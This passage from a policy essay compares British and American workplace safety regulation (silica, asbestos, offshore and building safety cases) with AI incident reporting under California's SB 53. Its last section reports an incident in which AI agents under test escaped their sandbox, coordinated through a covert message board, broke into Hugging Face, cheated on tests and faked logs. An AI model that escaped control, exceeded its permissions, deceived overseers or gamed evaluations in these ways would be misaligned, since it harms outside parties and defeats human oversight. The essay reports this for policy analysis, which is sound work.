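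Industry lawyers attacked the model behind these numbers, arguing that silica might do no harm below some threshold. OSHA pointed to studies that found a risk of lung cancer at 36 and even 10 micrograms, so any threshold was probably below the new limit. The lawyers also argued that a short, intense exposure does more damage than the same dose spread over decades, in which case the model would exaggerate the danger of low concentrations. OSHA answered that the studies showing this effect mostly involved 500 or 2,000 micrograms, far above anything the old limits allowed. Finally, the lawyers objected that one of the main studies had smoking records for only half its workers. OSHA conceded that full records would have been better, but considered the study sound enough to use.

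The D.C. Circuit asked only whether OSHA had reputable evidence and had explained why it rejected the contrary studies, not which side had the better science. It found that OSHA had met both requirements for lung disease and lung cancer. It did not rule on OSHA's kidney disease finding, the basis for 193 of the forecast deaths (30%), because the other findings were enough to justify the rule.

This standard is fairly generous to regulators, who can act on a well-supported estimate without identifying individual victims. But OSHA could meet it only because others had spent decades measuring dust and following the workers who breathed it, and no such records exist for slow harms from AI.

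### Controlling the dust

An exposure limit applies to the air, so an employer can break it before anyone is ill. OSHA's limit is an average over eight hours. A worker who cuts concrete for two hours in air containing 200 micrograms of silica per cubic meter, and spends the other six hours in clean air, averages 50, which is the limit. To measure exposure, the worker wears a small pump that draws air through a filter, and a laboratory measures the silica on it. Employers must first try to reduce the dust with equipment such as water sprays or extractors. If exposure is still above the limit, they must also provide respirators.

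Sampling suits a factory, where the same people do the same job in the same place. Builders complained that they could not sample every shift, job and work area on sites that change constantly, according to OSHA's *Summary of Major PRA-related Public Comments from Respirable Crystalline Silica Final Rule*. OSHA responded by allowing more flexible ways of assessing exposure. It also gave construction an alternative called Table 1, a list of common dusty tasks with the precautions for each. A stationary masonry saw, for example, must have a built-in system that keeps water flowing onto the blade, and the contractor must follow the manufacturer's instructions. A contractor who meets both requirements is exempt from the limit and the sampling.

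Table 1 is easy to follow and enforce, because a small contractor needs no laboratory and an inspector can see whether water is running. It is also harder to satisfy with paperwork than a duty to write a site safety plan. OSHA expected employers in all industries to spend $661 million a year on equipment and other engineering controls under the silica rule, and only $44 million on the written plans it requires. But a contractor can obey Table 1 on a site where silica in the air is still above the limit, so workers depend on OSHA having chosen the right precautions.

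A construction employer must offer health surveillance, meaning regular medical examinations, to anyone the rule requires to wear a respirator for at least 30 days a year. The unions objected that builders often move between employers. A bricklayer who wears a respirator for 20 days with each of three contractors is not entitled to an examination from any of them. The court upheld the 30-day threshold anyway. Most of the results go only to the worker unless the worker agrees to share them, which should make people less afraid that they will lose their job because of an examination. But silicosis is irreversible, so an examination can at best stop it from getting worse. Without the protection the unions wanted, a worker who follows a doctor's advice to avoid dust may lose pay.

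A ban is simpler than any of these, if there is a substitute. Nobody can ban silica from building sites, because concrete contains it. New Jersey instead banned the dry cutting and grinding of masonry in 2004, twelve years before the federal rule. Asbestos was easier to replace, but Britain regulated asbestos factories in 1931, brought in wider controls in 1969, banned brown and blue asbestos in 1985 and banned white asbestos only in 1999. Industry used asbestos most heavily between 1950 and 1980, long after the first rules. Much of it is still in older buildings, where builders can disturb it by drilling into a wall.

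### Whether the controls worked

Measurements of asbestos in people's lungs show that exposure in Britain dropped rapidly during the 1970s and probably kept falling in the 1980s, according to HSE. Yet mesothelioma deaths kept rising until they levelled off in the 2010s at around 2,500 a year, about ten times as many as in the early 1970s. Someone judging the controls by the number of deaths in 1995 would have concluded that they were failing.

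Breaking the figures down by age gives an earlier and better answer. Death rates among people under 75 have been falling for some time, and most people now under 65 started work when employers were beginning to control asbestos much more tightly. Among people born between 1945 and 1965, those born later had less asbestos in their lungs, and their mesothelioma rates up to age 50 were lower by a similar proportion. This is good evidence that reducing exposure prevents the disease.

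The law's share of the reduction is harder to estimate because, as with other national safety laws, there is no control group. The 1985 ban cannot explain a fall that was already rapid in the 1970s. The timing fits the 1969 regulations better, but it also fits the decline of British shipbuilding. HSE thinks the heaviest exposures, in industries such as shipbuilding, may have ended first, while those in construction continued after 1970.

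Death counts cannot yet show whether the American silica rule works, because most people now dying from silica exposure breathed the dust long before 2017. Researchers could find out much sooner by comparing air samples from the same tasks before and after builders had to comply. But contractors who follow the precautions in the rule's Table 1 do not have to take samples, so researchers may have little data on how well those precautions work when builders follow them carefully.

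## Safety cases: from the Piper Alpha oil platform to high-rise housing

Regulators can learn from falls on building sites because falls kill somebody almost every week. An oil platform may run for decades without a serious fire, then have one that kills most of its crew in a night, so its regulator cannot wait for accidents to learn which precautions are missing. In several British industries where disasters are rare but severe, the operator must argue in advance, in a safety case, that the risk is acceptable. Under an Act passed in 2022, the people responsible for tall blocks of flats in England must do something similar and must also report dangerous defects. These two duties together are closer to the proposals for AI developers than any of the rules that protect workers on building sites.

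### Claim, argument and evidence

A safety case starts with a claim, for example that an aircraft is safe to fly on a certain kind of mission. The operator then gives evidence for the claim and an argument for why the evidence is good enough. The safety engineer Tim Kelly, whose work the Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases* follows, says that people often collect test reports but neglect the argument, leaving the reader to work out what the reports prove. Kelly also insists that any argument that a system is safe must state how and where people will use it.

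Suppose that the twelve-storey British block of flats is now finished, with 90 flats and one staircase. The owner claims that a fire in one flat will not kill anyone in another, even if the neighbours stay indoors. An invented safety case for this claim might look like this:

| Supporting claim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Walls, floors and front doors will hold the fire inside the flat until firefighters arrive | Building drawings; a survey of 20 front doors | Nobody has drilled through a wall since and left a gap |
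| The outer wall will not carry the fire upwards | A laboratory test of the cladding; photographs from six places where a surveyor removed a panel | The other panels are the same product |
| Smoke will stay out of the staircase | Last month's test of the smoke vents | Residents do not wedge the stair doors open |
| Firefighters can get water to every floor | A pressure test of the water pipe | Parked cars do not block the fire engine |

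The argument is that fire or smoke can reach a neighbour only through the inside of the building, up the outside or by the stairs, and that something blocks each route for long enough. A sceptical regulator can object that there may be another route, such as a rubbish chute, or that the laboratory may have tested a different panel from the one on the wall. Or suppose the surveyor checked 20 front doors and found two that did not close properly, and the owner repaired those two. At that rate, about seven of the 70 unsurveyed doors are also faulty, and the number could easily be twice as high, so the owner should check them all before claiming that front doors will hold back a fire.

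In the construction phase plan for the same block, the principal contractor set out how crews would manage the work, such as who would put up guardrails and when. An inspector can check whether the crews follow such a plan. Checking a safety case is harder, because a company can follow all its own procedures and still be wrong about the risk. Unlike a criminal court, which presumes innocence, the regulator does not presume that a system is safe until somebody proves otherwise.

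The evidence for a complicated system can run to thousands of documents. Engineers therefore distinguish the safety case, which is the whole argument and all its supporting evidence, from the safety case report, which summarises it at a particular date. The case has to change when the system does. If the owner of the block replaces the cladding, for example, the old laboratory test no longer supports the claim about the outer wall.

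### Piper Alpha

Safety cases began in the nuclear industry in the 1950s, according to *Safety Cases* (Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, 2021). The offshore oil industry adopted them because of an accident on Piper Alpha, a platform in the North Sea. On July 6, 1988, workers there started a pump without knowing that colleagues had removed its safety valve for maintenance. Gas escaped and exploded. Neighbouring platforms kept pumping into shared pipelines, which fed the fire, and 167 people died.

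Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, reported in 1990. He wanted the people whom a failure would directly affect to be responsible for safety, and he described a safety case as the means by which an operator "demonstrates to itself the safety of its activities". He also wanted operators to keep discussing the case with the regulator after submitting it. The Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations followed in 1992. An operator had to send its safety case to HSE and could not run the platform unless HSE accepted it.

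This approach suited a wider change in British law. Before 1974, most workplace safety rules prescribed a particular precaution, and governments tended to add a new rule after each accident. The Health and Safety at Work Act of that year set general goals and left employers to work out how to meet them. According to the Military Aviation Authority, the main reason for the change was that regulators lacked the resources to keep detailed rules up to date with technology.

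### Three quiet decades

In the thirty years after 1992, no fire on a British platform killed anywhere near as many people. That is encouraging, but it proves little. Companies had been drilling in the British North Sea for nearly 25 years when Piper Alpha burned. If a disaster on that scale happened once every 25 years on average, and the new regulations made no difference, the probability of having none in 30 years would be

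$$P(0) = e^{-30/25} \approx 0.30$$

A law that had no effect would therefore have had about a 30% chance of looking like a success. The average of one disaster every 25 years is also a rough estimate from a single event, and is compatible with a true rate anywhere between one in about five years and one in about a thousand. Thirty years without a disaster would be strong evidence of improvement if the true rate had been at the higher end of that range, but almost none if it had been at the lower end.

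Ordinary workplace deaths are a poor measure of disaster risk, because a platform can have few falls and still be close to an explosion. Oil and gas leaks are a better measure, because they are far more common than disasters, most major platform fires start with one, and operators have to report them to HSE. But a fall in reported leaks may only mean that operators are reporting fewer of them, as with injuries on building sites. Even a real fall would be hard to attribute to safety cases, because around the same time the government moved responsibility for offshore safety from the Department of Energy to HSE and required emergency valves on the pipelines connected to platforms. Every operator had to write a safety case, so there are no British platforms without one for comparison.

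The evidence from other industries is no better. Habli and colleagues, who work on safety cases themselves, found little serious research into whether the money spent on a safety case would do more good if spent on other safety work. The main study they found relied on earlier literature and interviews with people in the field. They dismiss success stories from big projects as "little more than detailed anecdotes". They add that companies rarely publish their safety cases and that few funders pay for this kind of research.

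They also point out that a fair test would compare safety cases with alternatives, such as detailed technical rules that a company must follow. Asking whether safety cases have any effect makes little sense, because writing one always changes something, if only by taking engineers away from other work.

### The Nimrod safety case

The best-documented failure of a safety case involved a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan on September 2, 2006, shortly after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. Fuel had leaked onto a hot pipe in a part of the fuselage that the crew could not reach.

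The Ministry of Defence had commissioned a safety case for the Nimrod from its manufacturer, BAE Systems. It took nearly four years to produce, cost over £400,000 and was finished in March 2005, eighteen months before the fire. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry and wrote *The Nimrod Review* (2009), called it "a lamentable job from start to finish" (quoted in *Normalisation of Deviance*, London Review of Books).

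Some of the errors were factual. According to the safety case, the area where the fire later broke out had fire detection and suppression, but it had neither. The safety case described the hot pipe as in use only while the engines were starting, but crews used it throughout the flight. It put the chance of a leak from a fuel coupling at one in a million flying hours. The RAF recorded about 30 such leaks in 1988, and by 2006 there was one every fortnight.

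People who flew or repaired Nimrods could have corrected these errors, but staff at the aircraft's base did not know that the safety case existed. The only computer with full access to it was at a BAE Systems site. The contractor's reports also left 40% of the hazards open, and the independent reviewers failed to stop this. According to Haddon-Cave, the underlying problem was that everyone involved assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, so they thought they were writing down something they already knew.

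A bad safety case can be worse than none. If it wrongly states that an area has fire suppression, an engineer who reads it has less reason to worry about fuel leaking there.

In *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety*, a speech for the 25th anniversary of Piper Alpha, Haddon-Cave (2013) told the oil industry that safety cases had produced a culture of "paper safety" in some places. He said they were too long, too obscure, and often written by outside consultants with little experience of the equipment. The MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* describes the same problem as a "Paperwork Culture", in which employees spend their time writing arguments that a system is safe instead of making it safe. Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases, but he wanted the armed forces to make them short, write them in-house and call them "risk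 cases" so that nobody would begin by assuming the system was safe.

### Does arguing for safety make people overlook danger?

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has a more basic objection, which applies even to well-made safety cases. Engineers who have to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is, and to overlook or explain away signs that it is not, which psychologists call confirmation bias. *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (Leveson 2016) compares safety cases with other ways of deciding whether to certify a system. Leveson has also suggested that regulators who read a company's argument come to share the company's way of thinking.

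Other safety engineers disagree. In a post to a professional mailing list, *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, Ladkin (2014) asked why the engineers who check civil aircraft designs do not suffer badly from the bias if it is such a big problem. Another post on the list, *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, reports that some companies present the same case for the same equipment to civil aviation authorities and to regulators who require safety cases. It also reports seeing no systematic bias among the people who assess safety cases.

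Both posts rely on professional experience, which is weak evidence about a bias that people do not notice in themselves. The comparison with aviation suggests that other kinds of certification may have the same problem, but this defends safety cases only if the alternatives are equally biased. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, is more pessimistic and cites research showing that it is extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, to produce a safety case free of the bias. Habli and colleagues reject some criticisms of safety cases, such as the claim that engineers only ever write them at the end of a project, but consider the criticism about confirmation bias credible.

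Timing affects how honest a safety case can be. If engineers discover a serious danger after finishing the design, they can change it at great expense, restrict how people use the system, or find a reason to call the danger acceptable. Kelly calls the result of the last choice an "apologetic safety case". Engineers who start writing the safety case early can still fix the dangers they find.

The main practical answer to Leveson is to require someone to look for reasons the system might be dangerous. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) proposes a method that makes this search part of writing the case. The answer also requires a reader outside the company who wants to find flaws in the case and knows enough to do so. Kelly warns that industries tend to train people to write safety cases but forget to train people to criticise them. A former railway inspector told Lord Cullen's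 later inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove train crash that auditors checked whether companies were following their accepted safety cases but seldom asked whether the cases were adequate.

After the Nimrod inquiry, the Ministry of Defence set up the Military Aviation Authority as a regulator separate from the people who run the aircraft. Each type of military aircraft must now have a named commander responsible for its safety case. The Authority refuses to supply a template, because people might fill it in without thinking. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) lists the Nimrod failures in an appendix to *Safety cases*, its guide for inspectors.

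These reforms put the right people in charge but did not solve the problem. The armed forces still call the documents safety cases, and the Military Aviation Authority admits that those for military aircraft have "all too often" been collections of evidence with nothing connecting it to the claim. The Authority commissioned a study of what was going wrong, and the researchers reported in 2016, ten years after the fire.

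### High-rise housing after Grenfell

On June 14, 2017, a fire started in a fourth-floor kitchen in Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in west London. It spread up the outside of the building through combustible cladding added in a recent refurbishment, and 72 people died. Firefighters at first told residents to stay in their flats. That advice is sensible if a fire will stay in the flat where it starts, but the cladding meant that it might not. An up-to-date safety case for the tower would have had to include a claim about the new cladding, although that claim could have been wrong, as claims in the Nimrod's safety case were.

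Judith Hackitt, a former chair of HSE, led a review of the building regulations and published her final report in May 2018. The Building Safety Act became law in April 2022, according to Build UK, a construction industry body. The Act set up the Building Safety Regulator (BSR), at first as part of HSE. The duties for occupied buildings apply in England to blocks that contain at least two homes and are at least seven storeys or 18 metres high.

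Each building has one or more "accountable persons", usually the owner or a company responsible for repairs. One of them is the principal accountable person, who must register the building before anyone lives there and write the safety case report.

| Stage | Who acts | What BSR receives | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before building work | Developer or owner | Application for approval of the design, known as gateway 2 | Before work starts |
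| Design and construction | Principal designer and principal contractor | Mandatory occurrence notice, then a full report | Notice as soon as possible; report within 10 calendar days |
| Occupation | Principal accountable person | Safety case report | When BSR calls the building in for a certificate, or asks for the report |
| Occupation | Accountable persons | Mandatory occurrence notice, then a full report | Notice as soon as possible; report within 10 calendar days |

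The government's guide *Preparing a safety case report* asks owners to describe the building's structure, fire protection, escape routes and past problems. They must also describe how a fire or collapse might happen, how likely it is and how bad it would be, and explain any recommended repairs they have not made. If they cannot find some information, they must explain how they looked for it.

Most of the guide is a list of things to describe. An owner could fill in every heading, from the number of staircases to the type of balcony, without arguing that a fire will stay in one flat. The Institution of Structural Engineers' *Preparing safety case reports for Higher-Risk Buildings under the Building Safety Act* is closer to offshore practice because it teaches engineers to set out claims, argument and evidence.

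The timing also differs from offshore practice, where an oil company needed HSE to accept its safety case before it could run a platform. Most tall blocks in England already had residents when the law took effect, and people can live in a block for years before BSR reads its safety case report. BSR issues a building assessment certificate if it is satisfied that the accountable persons are meeting their duties, but residents do not have to leave if it refuses one.

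### Reporting dangerous defects

According to the government's guide *Submitting mandatory occurrence notices and reports*, mandatory occurrence reports cover structural failures and fire safety problems that have killed or seriously injured a significant number of people, or would be likely to put a significant number at risk. For example, the principal designer or contractor must report a load miscalculation found in the plans during construction if it could cause a collapse once people live in the building. In most cases they must report a problem even if they fix it immediately.

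This duty protects residents but does very little for construction workers. The guide excludes general site accidents and failures of temporary structures. If a scaffold collapsed and killed ten workers, the employer would have to report the deaths under RIDDOR, but nobody would have to send BSR an occurrence report unless the building itself was also dangerous. The Act therefore provides little evidence about how to reduce deaths on building sites.

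Failing to report without a reasonable excuse is an offence, but the company has to judge what counts as "likely" and what number of people is "significant". According to HSE, diving contractors often use a similar phrase in RIDDOR to avoid reporting. Fees may also discourage reports, because BSR charges for any investigation that follows a report, though not for receiving it.

People who are afraid to report officially can use a separate voluntary scheme. According to the Building Safety Regulator's *How voluntary occurrence reporting helps us learn and improve*, the scheme is open to anyone, plays no part in enforcement, and publishes reports without names so that the industry can learn from them. Having two schemes is one way to avoid the conflict between learning and enforcement that Wei and Heim describe.

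A count of mandatory reports would not show whether the reporting duty works, because nobody knows how many reportable defects exist. A household survey can reveal unreported injuries at work, but it can't reveal a missing fire barrier behind a wall, because residents can't see it. BSR promised in its *Building control approval application data* to publish figures on investigations and enforcement, which should at least show how often it acts on what it learns.

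### The regulator's first results

BSR began calling buildings in for certificates in April 2024 and had called almost 2,000 by July 2026, according to Propertymark's *Higher-risk building reforms aim to make safety processes more proportionate* (2026). Assessments were taking twice as long as BSR had expected, and it had refused 66% of the applications made so far that year.

BSR said in May 2026 that 13,699 buildings were registered, in response to a freedom of information request that the company Brocade describes on its blog. It had approved or refused 1,012 applications, about 40 a month. At that pace, deciding the rest would take another 26 years.

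BSR started with the buildings it considered riskiest, including very tall blocks and those with the same type of cladding as Grenfell, according to Chambers' *A year of transition for the Building Safety Regulator*. A refusal may also reflect poor evidence about a safe building. The refusal rate therefore does not mean that two thirds of tall blocks are dangerous.

Wedlake Bell's *Government moves to make higher-risk building safety requirements more proportionate* (2026) reports BSR's explanation that many applicants proved they had procedures without showing that the procedures controlled the risk. This is the Nimrod problem again, and the official guide's long list of headings may have encouraged it. But BSR said in the May release that it does not record the reasons for refusals. Its explanation must therefore come from its assessors' impressions, and nobody can check how many applications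 failed for this reason.

The high refusal rate is a good sign in one respect, because it shows that somebody is reading the documents critically. That takes skilled staff, and BSR evidently had too few. In July 2026 it announced that it would call in new buildings only where necessary while it designed a system that concentrates on the greatest risks. It plans to start with organisations that run several tall blocks, and to allow more preparation time for volunteers who manage their own building, some of whom had struggled with the requirements and passed large bills on to residents. Owners still have to report dangerous defects and keep a safety case report, whether or not BSR has called them in.

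Developers have faced long delays at gateway 2, the approval they need before building work starts. The median approval time fell from 43 weeks to 22 in the year to August 2026, according to Fire Safety Matters' *Gateway 2 approvals continue to rise reports BSR* (2026). Even the shorter wait can make a building less safe. An owner may repair a broken fire alarm at once, but replacing it can require full approval, and residents may have to pay guards to patrol for fires until the work is done. The government consulted in 2026 on letting owners do such work first and seek approval afterwards.

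BSR was still part of HSE on January 6, 2026 (Building Safety Regulator, *January 2026 news and updates*, 2026), but the government made it a separate body later that month. Jennifer Rubin is leading an independent review of the whole regime, which the government opened on December 7, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *UK Opens Building Safety Review as Housing Delivery Faces Scrutiny* (2026). She will consider whether the rules can protect residents without holding back new homes, and is collecting evidence until January 17, 2027.

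Rubin will have little evidence about lives saved. BSR has assessed buildings for less than three years, and a fire as deadly as Grenfell is so rare that even a decade without one would prove almost nothing. Smaller fires could provide an earlier test, because fire services record how far each fire spreads whether or not the owner reports anything to BSR. Researchers could compare how often fires spread beyond the flat where they started in six-storey and seven-storey blocks, before and after the Act. Normally, only the seven-storey blocks need a safety case. Researchers would have to allow for other changes that affected tall blocks more, such as the removal of dangerous cladding and the 2018 ban on combustible outer walls in new tall blocks.

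## California's SB 53 and the AI break-in at Hugging Face

Since January 1, 2026, California's SB 53 has required developers of the most powerful AI models to report certain dangerous events to the state. It was the first law of its kind in the United States. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their test environment and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. State officials concluded that OpenAI did not have to report this, mainly because nobody was physically hurt.

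### What the law requires

After Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, he convened a group of experts, who published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) the following June. They recommended transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protections as the first priorities, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63*. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 1047, put these recommendations into a narrower bill, SB 53, and Newsom signed it in September 2025.

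SB 53 defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose AI model using more than $10^{26}$ computing operations (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

| Duty | Who has it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Large frontier developers | Review every year; publish major changes within 30 days |
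| Publish a transparency report | All frontier developers | By the time they release a new model |
| Send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | Large frontier developers | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule |
| Report a critical safety incident | All frontier developers | Within 15 days of discovering it |

In the framework, a company explains how it decides whether a model's abilities are dangerous, what precautions it takes if they are, and how it protects the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. The company must follow its own framework, but no official approves it. An earlier version of the bill set no particular standards for these documents, according to a California Assembly analysis. The framework is more like a British construction phase plan than a safety case, because the company describes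 its precautions without having to prove that they are sufficient.

The public can read the framework, except for passages the company removes to protect trade secrets or security. But the company may weaken the framework if it publishes the new version and a justification. According to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the non-profit Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if they came close to certain danger points.

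A transparency report gives basic facts about a new model, such as its intended uses and any restrictions on them. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments and say to what extent outside evaluators were involved. A model that is never released outside the company needs no transparency report, so the state learns about its risks mainly from the quarterly summaries sent to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES).

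Incident reports also go to Cal OES. A report only has to give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description, and whether the company was using the model internally. If the event poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Members of the public can report incidents too, but Cal OES only has to review the developers' reports.

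The reports and quarterly summaries are exempt from public records requests, but Cal OES may share incident reports with the Legislature, the governor, other state agencies and the federal government. From January 1, 2027, Cal OES must also produce a yearly summary of the incidents it has reviewed, without identifying the companies. So few companies train models of this size that, to keep them anonymous, the summary might have to leave out almost everything except the number of incidents.

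The state Attorney General can sue for a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million. The penalty clause names only large frontier developers, so a smaller one must report incidents but apparently faces no fine under this law if it doesn't. The law also protects employees responsible for managing these risks if they tell the Attorney General about a violation. This protection could matter more than the fine, because even a death on a building site sometimes comes to light only through a tip, and an AI incident inside a company's own computers is easier to hide.

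### From a message board to a break-in

In May and June 2026, OpenAI was training several research models that it did not intend to release. Each copy of a model worked as an agent on its own task. For many tasks, OpenAI had blocked the agents from reaching the internet or each other. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), on May 12 an agent left a note on an internal software service, asking other agents for a missing file. Agents then used the service as a message board. On May 26 one agent found a way onto the internet, and agents shared such methods with each other.

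A team at OpenAI noticed some of this in late May, but the people who later led the security response did not realise what it meant. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert about agents using the message board to move through the company's network. On-call staff decided they did not need to stop the test, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). By July 4 the agents had overloaded the software service, causing it to fail. OpenAI repaired the service, which happened to erase the message board, and restarted its tests. By July 8 the agents had built a new message board.

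The tests measured how well the models could hack, so OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally stop them from trying. The agents were supposed to attack practice targets in an isolated environment. Instead, some went looking for the answers to the test, and on July 11 they broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 700 agents took part in the attack, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

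Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) of July 16, it reported that the attacker had reached some internal datasets and several credentials, but that it had found no tampering with its public models. It had informed law enforcement. It knew that an AI system had carried out the attack, but did not know whose it was. OpenAI linked the attack to its own models on July 20, after a security alert the day before, and announced the link on July 21 (OpenAI, 2026). A week later it added that its models had also used exposed credentials to get into four accounts on other services.

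This was a control incident, an event in which an AI agent takes significant actions that it was not instructed to take and that breach the limits its operator set. OpenAI called it a "warning shot".

OpenAI's investigation also found that the agents rarely gave up, even on tasks that may have been impossible, which is the kind of lesson accident reports are meant to provide. Of the 898 tasks in the hacking test, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Most of the agents had already obtained the answer by cheating, but kept going because they wrongly believed that the test would also check how they had found it. An engineer at another AI company could respond by removing impossible tasks or giving agents an acceptable way to stop. The short description that SB 53 requires would probably not have included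 these findings.

### Why the state did not require a report

At a legislative hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow, a Cal OES official, said the break-in "did not meet the threshold". Section 22757.11 of California's Business and Professions Code defines four kinds of critical safety incident. We assume that the models involved were large enough to count as frontier models.

| Kind of incident | What the definition requires | July 2026 |
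|---|---|---|
| Access to model weights | Someone gains unauthorised access to the weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury | No injury |
| Catastrophic harm | A single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of damage to property | Far too little harm |
| Loss of control | The loss of control causes death or bodily injury | Control lost, but no injury |
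| Deception | A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to produce that behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe | Disputed |

The break-in closely fits the law's description of a catastrophe in everything except scale. The description covers a model carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control, and the agents did both. But the harm was far less than $1 billion, and OpenAI's loss of control injured nobody. If an AI agent destroyed $900 million worth of another company's property, its developer would not have to report it unless the agent had also injured someone or the deception clause applied.

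A developer also does not have to report the theft of a model's weights unless it leads to an injury. If a criminal group stole the weights in March and used them to hurt someone in November, the developer would not have to report the theft until November, too late for the state to help prevent the harm. The part of the law that protects whistleblowers defines a critical safety incident slightly more broadly, and includes unauthorised access to weights that results in property damage.

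The deception clause is the only one that does not require harm. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, examined its conditions soon after the break-in and concluded that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report. They were unsure whether the agents had deceived OpenAI or simply used every available means to finish the task. The case for deception has since become stronger. According to Mission Local, an independent investigation found that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs.

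The exception for tests probably does not help OpenAI. It covers only a test "designed to elicit this behavior", meaning deception of the developer, and OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking. KQED reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation the company was running, but Arnold and Llerena thought that the break-in arguably fell outside the exception, and their reading seems better. Some of the earlier misconduct also took place during training, when the agents were not being evaluated for hacking.

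The hardest condition to satisfy is that the deception must show a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena considered the break-in a long way from mass injury or a billion dollars of damage. But OpenAI concluded that capable agents can now get around technical controls and take dangerous actions that nobody directed, which is close to the risk the law describes. A court could decide either way. A spokesperson for Cal OES told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable", which is true but doesn't settle whether this incident was reportable.

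Builders in Britain face a much lower threshold for reporting. If a crane's lifting gear fails, the contractor must report a dangerous occurrence under RIDDOR, even if the load lands on empty ground. The failure alone is enough to require a report, so nobody has to work out whether it made a disaster more likely.

A similar rule for AI might have alerted the state before the break-in. If SB 53 had required a report whenever an agent got onto the internet against its developer's instructions, OpenAI's report would have been due by mid-June, because its staff saw this happen in late May. That was almost a month before the agents reached Hugging Face. Cal OES could not have ordered OpenAI to stop, and its staff might not have understood the significance any better than OpenAI's did. But someone at OpenAI would have had to write down what had happened and decide whether it was serious, and the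 people who later restarted the tests might then have learned of it.

By contrast, the state would have learned very little if the break-in itself had been reportable, because the report would not have been due until August 4, fifteen days after July 20 and two weeks after OpenAI's public announcement.

### Where to set the threshold

Companies have some good reasons to want a high threshold. AI agents breach minor limits all the time. Arnold and Llerena cite METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, which found that agents "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks. OpenAI found that one of its models increasingly searched for hidden files and probed network settings during training. If every such attempt required a report, Cal OES would have to look for the few serious ones among thousands.

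A low threshold could also discourage testing. Without the exception for deliberate tests, a company that tried to make a model deceive it, in order to find such problems before release, would have to report each success and might be visited by investigators.

Cost is a weaker objection. When Newsom signed SB 53, Collin McCune of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that it "risks squeezing out startups" and feared that companies would have to follow 50 different sets of state rules, according to Fortune (2025). The concern about differing state rules has some merit. But few startups can afford to train a model with $10^{26}$ operations, and the most demanding duties apply only above $500 million in revenue. The incident report itself takes four short answers, and a large AI developer would hardly notice the cost even if it paid lawyers to check every word.

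The main objection to the high threshold is that the government would learn almost nothing from the reports. Arnold and Llerena point out that if companies report only mass casualties and enormous losses, the government will already know about them. They add that a company often can't tell whether an incident involved deception or a higher risk of catastrophe until someone has investigated it, yet SB 53 requires the company to answer those questions before it knows whether to report.

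The law's wording also leaves this judgement to the company. "Materially increased catastrophic risk" is at least as open to argument as the phrase that British diving contractors use to avoid reporting.

So far, the public has learned about control incidents mostly because companies chose to disclose them. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing far more than SB 53 would have required, even if the incident had been reportable. But voluntary disclosure leaves gaps. According to Mission Local, OpenAI let METR and another research group, Redwood Research, examine only 18 days of activity, from June 26 to July 13, and the groups agreed not to assess how well its safeguards had worked. They therefore could not investigate what the company had missed in May. Reuters later linked OpenAI to another incident in May that the company had not disclosed, in which agents hijacked a German website. Over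 time, voluntary disclosure may also put open companies at a disadvantage, because companies that stay silent avoid the criticism that open ones receive.

Arnold and Llerena would require reports of model theft and loss of control even when they cause no harm, and of other events that show unexpected abilities or security failures. They would let officials adjust the list by regulation. This should help avoid the problem with HSE's list of dangerous occurrences, which still leaves out tunnels. To limit the burden, they would let companies report less urgent events together at regular intervals and remove identifying details from some of them.

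A good starting point would be a rule that requires companies to report something they can observe, such as an agent entering a computer system outside its test environment without permission. This would exclude most ordinary cheating, and nobody would have to estimate the risk of a catastrophe. It probably wouldn't overwhelm Cal OES, since the governor's office refers to dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped from test environments and exploited weaknesses elsewhere. The number would rise if companies searched harder, but the extra reports would be useful. The rule would miss an agent that deceived its developer without leaving the test environment, so the law would still need its deception clause, preferably without the condition about catastrophic risk.

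### Who now wants a stronger law

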